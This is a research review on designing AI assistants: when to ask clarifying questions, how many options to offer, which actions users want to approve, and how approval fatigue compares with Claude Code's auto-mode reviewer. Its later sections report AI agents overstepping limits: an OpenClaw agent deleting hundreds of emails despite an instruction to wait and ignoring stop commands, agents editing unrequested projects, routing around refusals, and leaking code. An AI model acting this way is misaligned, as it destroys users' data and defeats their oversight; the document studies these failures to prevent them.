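In *Agency Over Time*, Sarraf and Iden (2026) designed an experiment to test whether this kind of control would keep unrequested help welcome over weeks of use. They plan to have people use an AI writing assistant for a business consulting task over four weeks, and to vary whether the person or the system starts each exchange and how far the person can direct the system. They expect people to feel less agency when the system starts the exchange, but to mind this less if they can direct the system.

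## When do clarifying questions and lists of options help?

Users can direct an assistant by answering its questions. A good question can prevent an hour of wasted work, but users also spend attention on questions whose answers don't help the assistant.

### A flight to Paris

Suppose the freelance writer types "book me a flight to Paris on Friday". He has left out many details, but the assistant doesn't need to ask about most of them.

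| Missing detail | Could it change the booking? | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Departure airport | Yes | His past bookings |
| Latest arrival time | Yes | His calendar, which shows an interview in Paris at 3 p.m. |
| Return flight | Yes | Perhaps his calendar, otherwise only he knows |
| Whether a low fare is worth a 6 a.m. start | Yes | Only he knows |
| Window or aisle seat | Barely, and he can change it later | His past bookings, or a guess |

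A clarifying question helps when the answer could change what the assistant does and the user knows something the assistant can't look up. "Would you rather fly at 6 a.m. for $90 or at 11 a.m. for $210?" meets both conditions.

When a user wants an assistant to choose a flight, asking "Shall I go ahead with the best flight?" doesn't help. The user will say yes, because nobody wants a worse flight, and the assistant will still have to guess what "best" means to them. If it chooses badly, the choice will now look like the user's decision. Asking "Which flight would you like?" above a list of 40 would get a useful answer, but the user would have to do the comparing they wanted the assistant to do.

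*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a similar test in its instructions for an agent, which has to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has a preference they didn't mention. For example, ten flights might match the writer's request even though he would be happy with only two.

### Training a model to look ahead

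Companies have mostly trained language models on ratings of single replies, which favour an answer that looks complete over a question. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on how each reply affected the next few turns. A second model simulated the user and continued the conversation from each possible reply. The training score rewarded a good final result and an engaging conversation, and fell as the conversation got longer.

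In one example, the user wanted code to split a text file into words. A reply with finished code looked more helpful at first, but the code also deleted common words, which the user hadn't asked for. A reply that asked about such choices scored higher once the simulation ran a few turns ahead.

The simulated users had a goal in mind, such as an article like one of 100 already published, but didn't spell it out at the start. When simply told to ask questions, the small model succeeded on 11% of coding problems and 12.5% of maths problems. The best trained versions of the same model succeeded on 14% and 16.5%. The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is an average of relative improvements, which makes the gains sound larger than they are.

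Wu and colleagues also tested the model on ambiguous and clear questions that weren't in its training data. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it failed to give a direct answer to 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o, so some of the improvement came from asking more often whether or not a question was ambiguous.

In a study of 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. The version that was told to ask questions, but not trained to, took the longest, and one person complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Some users of the trained model also had to repeat themselves.

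### Coding agents that guess

Agents that write software can also do a lot of work on a wrong assumption before anybody sees it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with 500 detailed reports of problems in real software projects. GPT-4o summarized each one, cutting code snippets and error messages in particular. Agents then worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who had the full report and would answer questions.

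Agents solved up to 74% more problems when they were required to ask questions than when they had only the summary. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report. When asking was optional, most models seldom asked. When told they could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions for 44% of the vague summaries and Claude Sonnet 3.5 for 81%. Telling Sonnet 4 that questions were critical to success cut its failures to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the instructions. Llama 3.1, when given the strongest encouragement, asked questions for 93% of the reports that were already complete.

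The summaries contained less detail than most real vague reports, which more often include some code or an error message. Asking clarifying questions may therefore help less in ordinary use.

Newer models still fail to recover many missing details. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could already do, then ran agents on the 285 vague versions to see whether the missing information mattered. With full instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 tasks in one set at least once in three attempts. It solved 47% of them with vague instructions, and 78% when it could also question a simulated user. Models differed widely in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked something in 97% of its attempts at those tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing in a set of coding tasks.

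The software around a model affects how often it asks for clarification. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five recent models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. To make 48 tasks vague, they removed the goal, the background information or the limits on what the agent could do, or made it ambiguous. In three of the harnesses, agents asked for clarification in about one vague run in ten. In the fourth, the same models asked in more than one in four.

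The agents' success rate fell from 76.5% with full instructions to 12.5% when the goal was missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by assuming that an agent that asked would have done as well as it did with full instructions. On that assumption, asking would have added 24 percentage points when the goal was missing but only 3 when the limits were missing.

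When the instructions left out the limits, agents finished 77.5% of their tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but every finished task broke at least one limit. This is a harsh test, since it judged agents on limits the request no longer mentioned. Even so, the result fits the conclusion of Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, that vague instructions mainly make agents guess, not fail. The writer's assistant would have to come back to him if there were no Friday flights, but if he needed a refundable ticket and hadn't said so, it could book the wrong fare without getting stuck.

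### Asking for things people know

An agent that notices that information is missing can still ask poor questions about it. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) compared sets of questions on 250 vague software reports. The coding agent solved 22.4% of the problems without asking questions and 41.6% with the complete report.

| Who wrote the questions | Average number | Problems solved |
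|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Small model trained to ask useful questions | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Same model, without training on what users can answer | 2.5 | 24.4% |

The small model learned to favour information that best predicted success, especially error messages, and to ask for facts users could supply. Without the second part of its training, its questions were almost worthless. Most people can copy an error message into a chat, but few know the order of a program's internal steps. Similarly, the writer knows whether he might have to change his flight, but probably not which fare class would allow it.

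The simulated users could answer only from the full report, and real people might know more or less than it contained. Still, even the best model's questions met that standard only about 37% of the time.

*CONTRA* (2026) presents a method for finding questions whose answers would change how a program behaves. With a limit of five questions, it was better than three other methods at finding the necessary questions and avoiding needless ones, for all four coding agents tested. An agent can also ask fewer questions if it explores the code first. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 did this and learned nearly as much from about four questions as Qwen 3 Coder learned from six.

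Late questions can be useless even when they are well chosen. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports experiments in which researchers supplied missing information at set points in a task. When they supplied a missing goal 10% of the way through, agents succeeded on 78% of one set of tasks. Success fell to 50% when the goal came 30% of the way through, and to 39% when it came 70% of the way through, which was no better than never receiving it. Information about which data to use kept much of its value until about halfway. On a different set of tasks, where the models chose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50% of the way through.

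The writer's assistant should therefore find out whether he wants a return ticket before it compares fares. His frequent-flyer number can wait until checkout.

It is harder to say how many questions people will tolerate, because simulated users don't get bored. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one test that the user was waiting to answer, and in another that the user was a busy executive. It asked the executive fewer than half as many questions and kept about two-thirds of the improvement in its partial scores. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), 33 people with programming experience each used one of three agents. Users often faulted GPT-5 for asking too few questions, while 79% of ratings of the number of questions asked by an agent trained to ask were "about right". The groups were small, and some people still found the trained agent's questions excessive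 or generic.

### Good and poor questions in web search

Search engines asked clarifying questions before chatbots did, so researchers have had longer to study how people react to them there. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people look up topics such as the city of Bellevue, Washington. Some saw an ordinary search page, and others saw questions above the results. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from. A poor one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

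People who saw no clarifying questions rated their satisfaction at 3.33 out of 5 on average. The average was also 3.33 in sessions where one good question followed another, but it was 3.04 where a good question followed a poor one and 2.97 where one poor question followed another. The good questions seem to have avoided annoying people, but they didn't make people any happier than an ordinary search page did. Ratings varied a lot between sessions, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

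Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, found that both middling and poor questions were harmful, and suggested that it may be better not to ask in such cases. This standard is hard to meet for an assistant that can't easily tell whether its own question is good.

Data from a working search engine look more favourable. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people used the clarification panel than across the search engine overall. But people choose whether to use a panel, and are more likely to when its question makes sense to them. The figure also doesn't show how the question affected people who ignored it.

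Users also give wrong answers. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people searching for a particular product answered between 11 and 21 questions on average, and 12–17% of their answers contradicted the product's description. Some gave up because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. If an assistant rules out every afternoon flight because of one hasty click, it may exclude the flight the user wants.

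### Feeling understood

Good questions can make people less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as finding an apartment or buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received an answer that met all the stated requirements in one scenario and answers with a planted mistake in two others. For example, someone who wanted to install a lock themselves and needed it in place within a week might get a plan for installing it themselves, but with delivery in two weeks.

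| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They also accepted more of its answers, including faulty ones. They had some reason to accept more, because the assistant's answers followed the preferences they had given, while the other group got options picked at random. But the difference between how often people accepted correct and faulty answers was similar in both groups, so the questions seem to have made people more accepting in general without helping them tell correct answers from faulty ones.

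People accepted 60% of answers with a mistake on a subject the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues had screened their questions for quality, and each question offered two options with a benefit and a drawback, so careful wording didn't prevent the problem. If the assistant asks the writer whether he minds an early start and then books an 11 a.m. flight, he may not notice that it leaves on Saturday.

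### How many options to offer

A question often comes with a list of possible answers, and a long list can put people off choosing. In *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper describe a tasting stall in a grocery shop that displayed either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted 60% of passing shoppers and the smaller one 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. The idea that too many options make people less likely to choose, or less happy with their choice, became known as the choice-overload hypothesis.

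Later experiments often failed to find the effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 of them in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and found an average effect close to zero. But the results varied widely, with more choice helping in some experiments and hurting in others.

An effect can average near zero and still appear in some situations. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman found that overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, when the task was difficult, when people were unsure what they wanted, and when they were trying to decide with little effort. People who delegate a task to an assistant are often in the last group. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) notes, in describing the meta-analysis, that people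 with clear preferences are less prone to overload. For example, a list of 20 flights won't trouble the writer if he always takes the cheapest direct one.

A recommendation may help when the options look alike. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) presents a mathematical model of someone who fears wasting effort on examining the wrong options. With enough similar options, that person may never start looking, and a recommendation gives them a place to begin. The paper presents this as a theory and does not test it in an experiment.

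There is little evidence on options that come with AI-written text. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) used four items, each with an explanation written by a language model, because people in a pilot felt overwhelmed by six. The study didn't compare the two list lengths, and four may be right only for items that each come with a paragraph to read.

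When the AI draws up the shortlist, it may leave out less common options that the user would like. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people's choices from lists of 150 options, such as films, with choices that AI agents made for them. The agents' choices were less distinctive and less varied. If an assistant picks hotels the same way, the writer may see four popular chains and miss the small hotel he would have loved.

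### Writing the question

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to keep lists short, put the most likely option first and describe how similar options differ. It also suggests preselecting the first option where that makes sense, so that people can move on quickly. That is reasonable for a plane seat, but a user might accept a preselected non-refundable fare without reading it, so the assistant should recommend a fare and let the user select it.

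For the Paris trip, the assistant could tell him that the 6 a.m. flight costs $90 and that the 11 a.m. flight costs $210 and lands two hours before his interview. It could recommend the earlier flight because a delay to the later one might make him miss the interview, and tell him he can choose something else. It wouldn't be worth asking him to choose between two flights that left ten minutes apart at the same price.

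The space for another answer lets the user correct the assistant if it has misunderstood the whole task. He might reply that the interview has moved to Monday, or that he would rather take the train. With only two buttons, he would have to pick a flight he didn't want or abandon the conversation.

If he doesn't reply, the assistant could place a free hold on the recommended fare if the airline offers one, but it shouldn't buy the ticket, because he hasn't yet given it permission to spend the money. When it asks for that permission, it should show the date, arrival time and refund terms again, even those he thinks he has already settled.

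## Which actions do people want to approve first?

Besides buying the Paris ticket, the freelance writer's assistant reads his calendar, saves a few fares to a file and perhaps emails his editor about the interview. If it asked permission before every step, he would probably stop reading the requests, so its designer has to choose which steps it should ask about. In the studies so far, people mostly wanted to be asked before an agent contacted someone, spent money or deleted something. They were much less concerned about an agent reading their material, unless it was private.

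### An email to a professor

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can change files, run commands and send messages. None had used it before. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

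| Task | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted to approve the email first far more than any other action. They also trusted the agent least with the email, although the difference in trust between the email and the schedule could be due to chance. There was no reliable evidence that they thought the email needed closer supervision, so they seem to have wanted to check it once before it went out rather than watch the agent work.

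The assignment check had the highest stakes, because a student who handed in the wrong version could lose marks, yet people wanted to approve it the least. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people want to approve an action, and that it probably matters more whether the action is irreversible and reaches someone else. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, so the study can't show which difference was responsible.

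The comparison is especially weak because the agent sent the email but never submitted the assignment. It only identified the right file for the student, which left very little to approve. If the agent had uploaded the file to the university's website, students might well have wanted to approve that too.

The study was small, and its students were technically skilled and all did the tasks in the same order. They were reacting to a version of OpenClaw that sends emails without showing them first. But they knew the email was going to a test account, and people might want approval even more if a real professor were going to read it.

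### Delegation regret

All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the email task, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning dissatisfaction with an agent for acting without the user's authorisation, even when it did the task well. They distinguish it from disappointment with poor work and from confusion about what a machine has done.

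In the schedule task, students asked for a plan, and the agent also saved it as a new file, which surprised eight of them. The schedule was useful and the file was harmless, but one student complained that the agent had "failed to mention" the file.

The email is a less clear example, because the task was to write and send it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". The student had approved sending an email but not its contents, and explained that they might have wanted to add or leave out some context.

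This reason concerns possible mistakes more than authority. Someone can be pleased with how an email turned out and still think it was unwise to send it unread. Horvitz's calculation would favour asking in such a case even if people had no special dislike of unauthorised acts. The students also rated the email task the least successful of the five, at 3.70 out of 5, so some of them may simply have disliked the email. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask people whether they would have approved the email unchanged, then check whether those who said yes still minded that the agent hadn't asked.

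The travel assistant's confirmation step hardly changed people's ratings, but it only showed users details they had supplied, whereas here the agent chose the wording of the email.

### Reading, changing and deleting files

People who build software have more experience with permission requests because coding agents make them often. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

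| What the agent wants | Survey answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Access with clear limits | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| To delete files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| To do something that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
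| Full administrator access | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| To delete files | Would never grant | 23.4% |

The first four rows compare one kind of request with others, so the 98.1% means that nearly everyone is more willing to let an agent read files than do other things, though they may not always allow it. Also, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

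Requests to read something were among both the most and the least acceptable, depending on what the agent would read. More people ruled out access to their email than ruled out deletion. That makes sense if they were thinking about what they could undo. Reading a file doesn't change it, but the owner can't take back a password once it has reached another company's servers. By contrast, a deleted file may still exist in a backup. One interviewee kept backups because they were wary of deletion, and preferred to delete files themselves even when the agent had a good reason to.

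Salerno and colleagues also found that a request's fit with the task matters. One interviewee would probably grant a permission that made sense for the job and decline one that seemed unrelated. This may explain why so many people ruled out access to their email, which a coding agent rarely needs but an assistant that manages someone's inbox can't work without. *How to let Claude send emails for you* (Vătu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude can now read, label, archive, forward and send Gmail messages, and that users can require it to get approval first. Practitioners who would never show a coding agent their email might accept this arrangement.

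The survey relied on volunteers, many recruited through industry contacts and social media. It recorded what people said about permissions, which may differ from what they do when a request interrupts their work.

### Purchases and phone calls

The most detailed evidence on spending comes from *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apple researchers of agents that operate websites by clicking and typing as a person would. Twenty employees of a large technology company gave instructions to what they thought was an agent, but a researcher in another room was controlling the mouse. Participants either booked holiday accommodation or shopped online, and the researcher deliberately made some mistakes.

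Participants consistently wanted the agent to get permission before doing anything irreversible. One gave the example of pressing "buy" on something that couldn't be cancelled. But they didn't want it to stop at every step before that. Another participant wanted it to log in, add the payment method and do everything else, then come back "just prior to finish". For the Paris trip, the agent would ask once, just before payment, and not when choosing a seat or filling in an address.

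One participant thought the amount of money mattered too. They predicted that other people would soon let an agent order pizza without hesitating, once it had worked correctly a few times, but would be more careful with large purchases. Cheng and colleagues didn't test how large a purchase had to be before people wanted to approve it.

Participants were uneasy about the agent contacting someone, even when no money was involved. In one task the agent started a voice call to customer service, which one participant found "a bit scary". The participant would have preferred the agent to say that help was available and ask whether this was a good time. Participants thought an agent should always hand control back before steps with social risks, even if the task had to wait for the user to return. For low-risk steps, some were happy for it to decide by itself while the user was away and report back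 later.

Familiarity also affected which actions people wanted to approve. One participant described registering a bus card for the first time and wanted the agent to go step by step because they didn't know what might go wrong, even though little was at stake. The same action may therefore need approval on a website the user has never seen but not on one they use every week.

Cheng and colleagues collected these views to map the choices designers face, and didn't report how many people held each one. Their participants, like the students and the software practitioners, knew more about technology than most people.

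### An agent that asks only about private details

If people want to approve messages, an agent that chats on their behalf could become tiresome. *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a compromise with 450 people in the United States. Each person gave three facts they were willing to share and three they wanted to keep private, such as a difficulty at work they wouldn't want colleagues to know about. An agent then took their place in a text chat with simulated colleagues or relatives.

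The agent had all the facts about the person, only the shareable ones, or none. It also had one of three levels of autonomy: it asked before sending each message, sent every message without asking, or asked only when a separate model flagged a message as sensitive. Combining these levels with the three kinds of personalisation gave nine groups of 50.

Among people whose agent knew their private facts, those with the intermediate version worried less about privacy than those who approved every message, by 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, and trusted the agent more, by 0.49 points. People whose agent never asked didn't differ reliably from those whose agent always asked. This may be because the drafts people had to approve also contained their secrets, which gave them a reason to distrust the agent even though they could stop it.

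Zhang and colleagues conclude that intermediate autonomy softens the privacy concerns that personalisation raises. The gap in concern between people whose agent knew everything and those whose agent knew nothing was 2.07 points when the agent always asked, but only 0.24 when it asked selectively. Their statistical model shows that this happened for two reasons:

| What the agent knew | Change in privacy concern with selective asking | Change in trust with selective asking |
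|---|---|---|
| Everything, including private facts | −0.79 | +0.49 |
| Only shareable facts | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| Nothing about the person | +1.03 | −0.10 |

*Each figure compares selective asking with approving every message. The second and third rows come from adding the model's coefficients.*

More than half of the narrowing came from people becoming more worried when the agent knew nothing about them. That agent had no personal information to reveal, so it rarely had a reason to ask, and people mostly watched it speak for them. Selective asking therefore helped when there was something to protect, but otherwise it may have felt like having no say.

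Selective asking also seems to have protected people about as well as approving everything. Among people whose agent knew their secrets, 28 of 50 noticed and removed at least one private detail when the agent asked selectively, compared with 30 of 50 when they had to approve every message. Across all three levels of autonomy, 37% of people whose agent revealed a secret didn't notice anything sensitive in its messages.

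The researchers replaced 14 people for whom the detector had failed, mostly by missing private details and never giving a correct warning, which made it look better than it was. In daily life, an agent that asks selectively would sometimes send private details without asking, and the experiment doesn't show how people would react to that. The researchers also found no reliable difference in how willing people were to use the three versions.

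### Six kinds of action

These studies don't provide a tested list of permissions, but they suggest where an assistant could start. In the table below, "evidence" means that people in at least one of the studies expressed the preference. "Inference" means that the preference is extrapolated from their answers to a case the studies didn't test separately.

| Action | Should the assistant ask first? | When the answer changes |
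|---|---|---|
| Reading | Usually not (evidence) | Ask about passwords and private data, or keep them off-limits (evidence) |
| Drafting | No (inference) | Tell the user if it also saves a file (evidence) |
| Reversible changes, such as labelling emails | No, but keep a record (inference) | Ask if the change doesn't fit the task (evidence) |
| Messages to other people | Yes, and show the final wording (evidence) | Routine messages could go without asking if they contain nothing private (inference) |
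| Spending | Yes, just before the final step (evidence) | Small, familiar purchases could go through under a limit (inference) |
| Deletion | Yes (evidence) | Files that the user can easily restore could count as reversible changes (inference) |

We can only infer how the students felt about drafting alone, because their email task combined writing with sending. They were relaxed about schedules and recommendations, which they could ignore, so they would probably have been relaxed about an unsent draft too. The software survey combined writing, deletion and extra privileges in one question, so it can't show how people feel about a change they could undo with one click.

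People tolerated an agent that sent ordinary group chat messages by itself, but nearly every student wanted to see an email to a professor before the agent sent it. A chat message is short and the sender can correct it in the next one, but a professor may judge a student on a single email. The writer might let his assistant confirm a meeting time by itself and still want to read anything it sends to an editor he hopes to work for.

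Some actions belong in more than one row. Moving an email to the bin is reversible until the bin empties. Accepting a meeting invitation changes the user's calendar and sends a message to the organiser, so the assistant should treat it as a message. If the assistant asked permission for the least reversible part of each action, it would avoid sending a message under a permission meant for tidying up.

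### An instruction to wait

Telling an agent to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw to look at her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) describes on his blog a screenshot of her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands. The OECD incident summary *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails and that she had to intervene at the computer because her remote commands didn't work.

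Willison quotes Yue's explanation that her inbox was too large. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation gets too long, the software around the model replaces earlier parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue said her instruction to wait had disappeared during compaction.

The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, so the trial gave no warning of the failure. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, though she may have missed one.

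Her instruction was only text in a conversation, and nothing else prevented the agent from deleting her emails. If the agent had been given read-only access to the account, the kind of access OpenAI's dots have when they do research between conversations, it could still have made its suggestions but couldn't have deleted any emails, even after losing the instruction.

Permissions can also fail to match what the user wants. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace while asking it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the practitioner hadn't requested. Another practitioner refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task a different way. The new method may have been acceptable, but the practitioner couldn't tell whether it respected the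 earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. If the writer refuses to let his assistant email a client about a late payment, for example, he probably doesn't want it to text the client instead.

### Measuring overreach

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, reports that agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of test runs. Two of the researchers had earlier worked on the group-chat experiment.

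The researchers started with 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone too far. For each, they wrote down the user's request, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions the request didn't authorise. In one case, the user wanted help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent found the correct fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

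The researchers turned these cases into 286 tasks by changing details such as the setting, the possible harm and the pressure on the agent to overstep. One pressure was a large amount of material that pushed an early instruction out of the model's view, much as Yue described. The agents worked with simulated email, files and other services. Nothing prevented them from overstepping, but they could always finish the task without doing so.

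Four models, each at two reasoning levels, ran in three harnesses, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the records and judged whether the agent had taken any of the unauthorised actions. A person who checked 100 of the runs agreed with 97 of its judgements. The overreach rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

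Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overreach in one of them. The test doesn't support that claim for everyday use, because every task came from a known failure and contained something that might tempt or mislead an agent. In 118 of the 286 tasks, this was a malicious instruction or a forged approval. Ordinary requests are probably safer on average. But the test could also miss overreach, since the judge looked only for actions on the list and each run had a five-minute limit.

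People in the other studies were most cautious about actions that could do lasting damage, but the agents were hardly more careful with such actions. In matched pairs of tasks, the agents overreached 17.9% of the time when the unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety, privacy, money or data, and 20.8% of the time when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Designers can't assume that an agent will avoid unauthorised actions of the kind its user most wants to approve.

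Agents overreached in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs in which they didn't. Asking may have helped, or the agents may have asked more often in runs where they were being careful anyway. The simulated user was also told to refuse any unauthorised action the agent proposed, which a tired or distracted person might not do. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real users before anyone treats the lower rate as an effect of asking.

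## Does approving every action protect the user, and what can replace it?

An agent that asks permission before every risky step protects users only if they read the requests. A freelance writer may have approved forty harmless requests since breakfast and be thinking about a deadline when the forty-first arrives. This loss of attention as requests pile up is called approval fatigue. Each request still interrupts the writer, but he no longer checks what he is approving.

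The problem is older than AI agents. People have long clicked through browser warnings about insecure websites. Early smartphones listed every permission an app requested at installation, and people often allowed too much or too little because they misunderstood the list or were tired of deciding. Phones now mostly ask when an app needs a permission, such as access to the owner's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that this suits apps because they request only a few permissions. An agent may need many pieces of data for one request, and often nobody can list them beforehand.

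### What users of a coding agent approve

Most of the data on approval requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until August 2026 asked by default before it ran most commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. When the agent presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time.

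Users who approved 97% of requests may still have been careful, because most commands are harmless. More worrying, by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had avoided some requests by writing a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Too many requests can therefore leave users with less protection than a few would.

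### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out how many dangerous requests people would stop. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

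Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

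Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Some probably couldn't tell what the command would do. In the invoice example, asking was only worthwhile if the writer caught more than about 27% of unwanted invoices, and testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands than that from the start.

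Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it was about to make. The testers had no projects of their own to protect, and a programmer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of her own work. The published results also don't show how many harmless commands the testers refused. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but 13.6% may well be an underestimate for people working on something they care about.

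Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting records from a company's live database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

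Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. For instance, if they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sends only some of the agent's actions to the second model. It first applies the user's standing rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require approval. If no rule applies, the agent can generally read files and edit those in its project folder, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions, such as running a command or contacting a website, go to the second model for review.

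Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that this model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the case again and reasons it through. The second look greatly reduces false alarms but lets more overreach through:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
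| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in the work of Anthropic's staff and the second from only 52 real cases of overreach, so the 17% is a rough figure. It also describes a model that Anthropic was using in March and has since replaced.

When overreach is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are overreach. At the rates in the table, auto mode would block about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless actions. If it asked the user about every block, most of its questions would be false alarms, and the user might soon learn to approve those as well.

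The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a plausible excuse can't affect its decision. It checks whether the user authorised that particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user told an agent to cancel a job running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have been somebody else's. Auto mode's rules would block that deletion.

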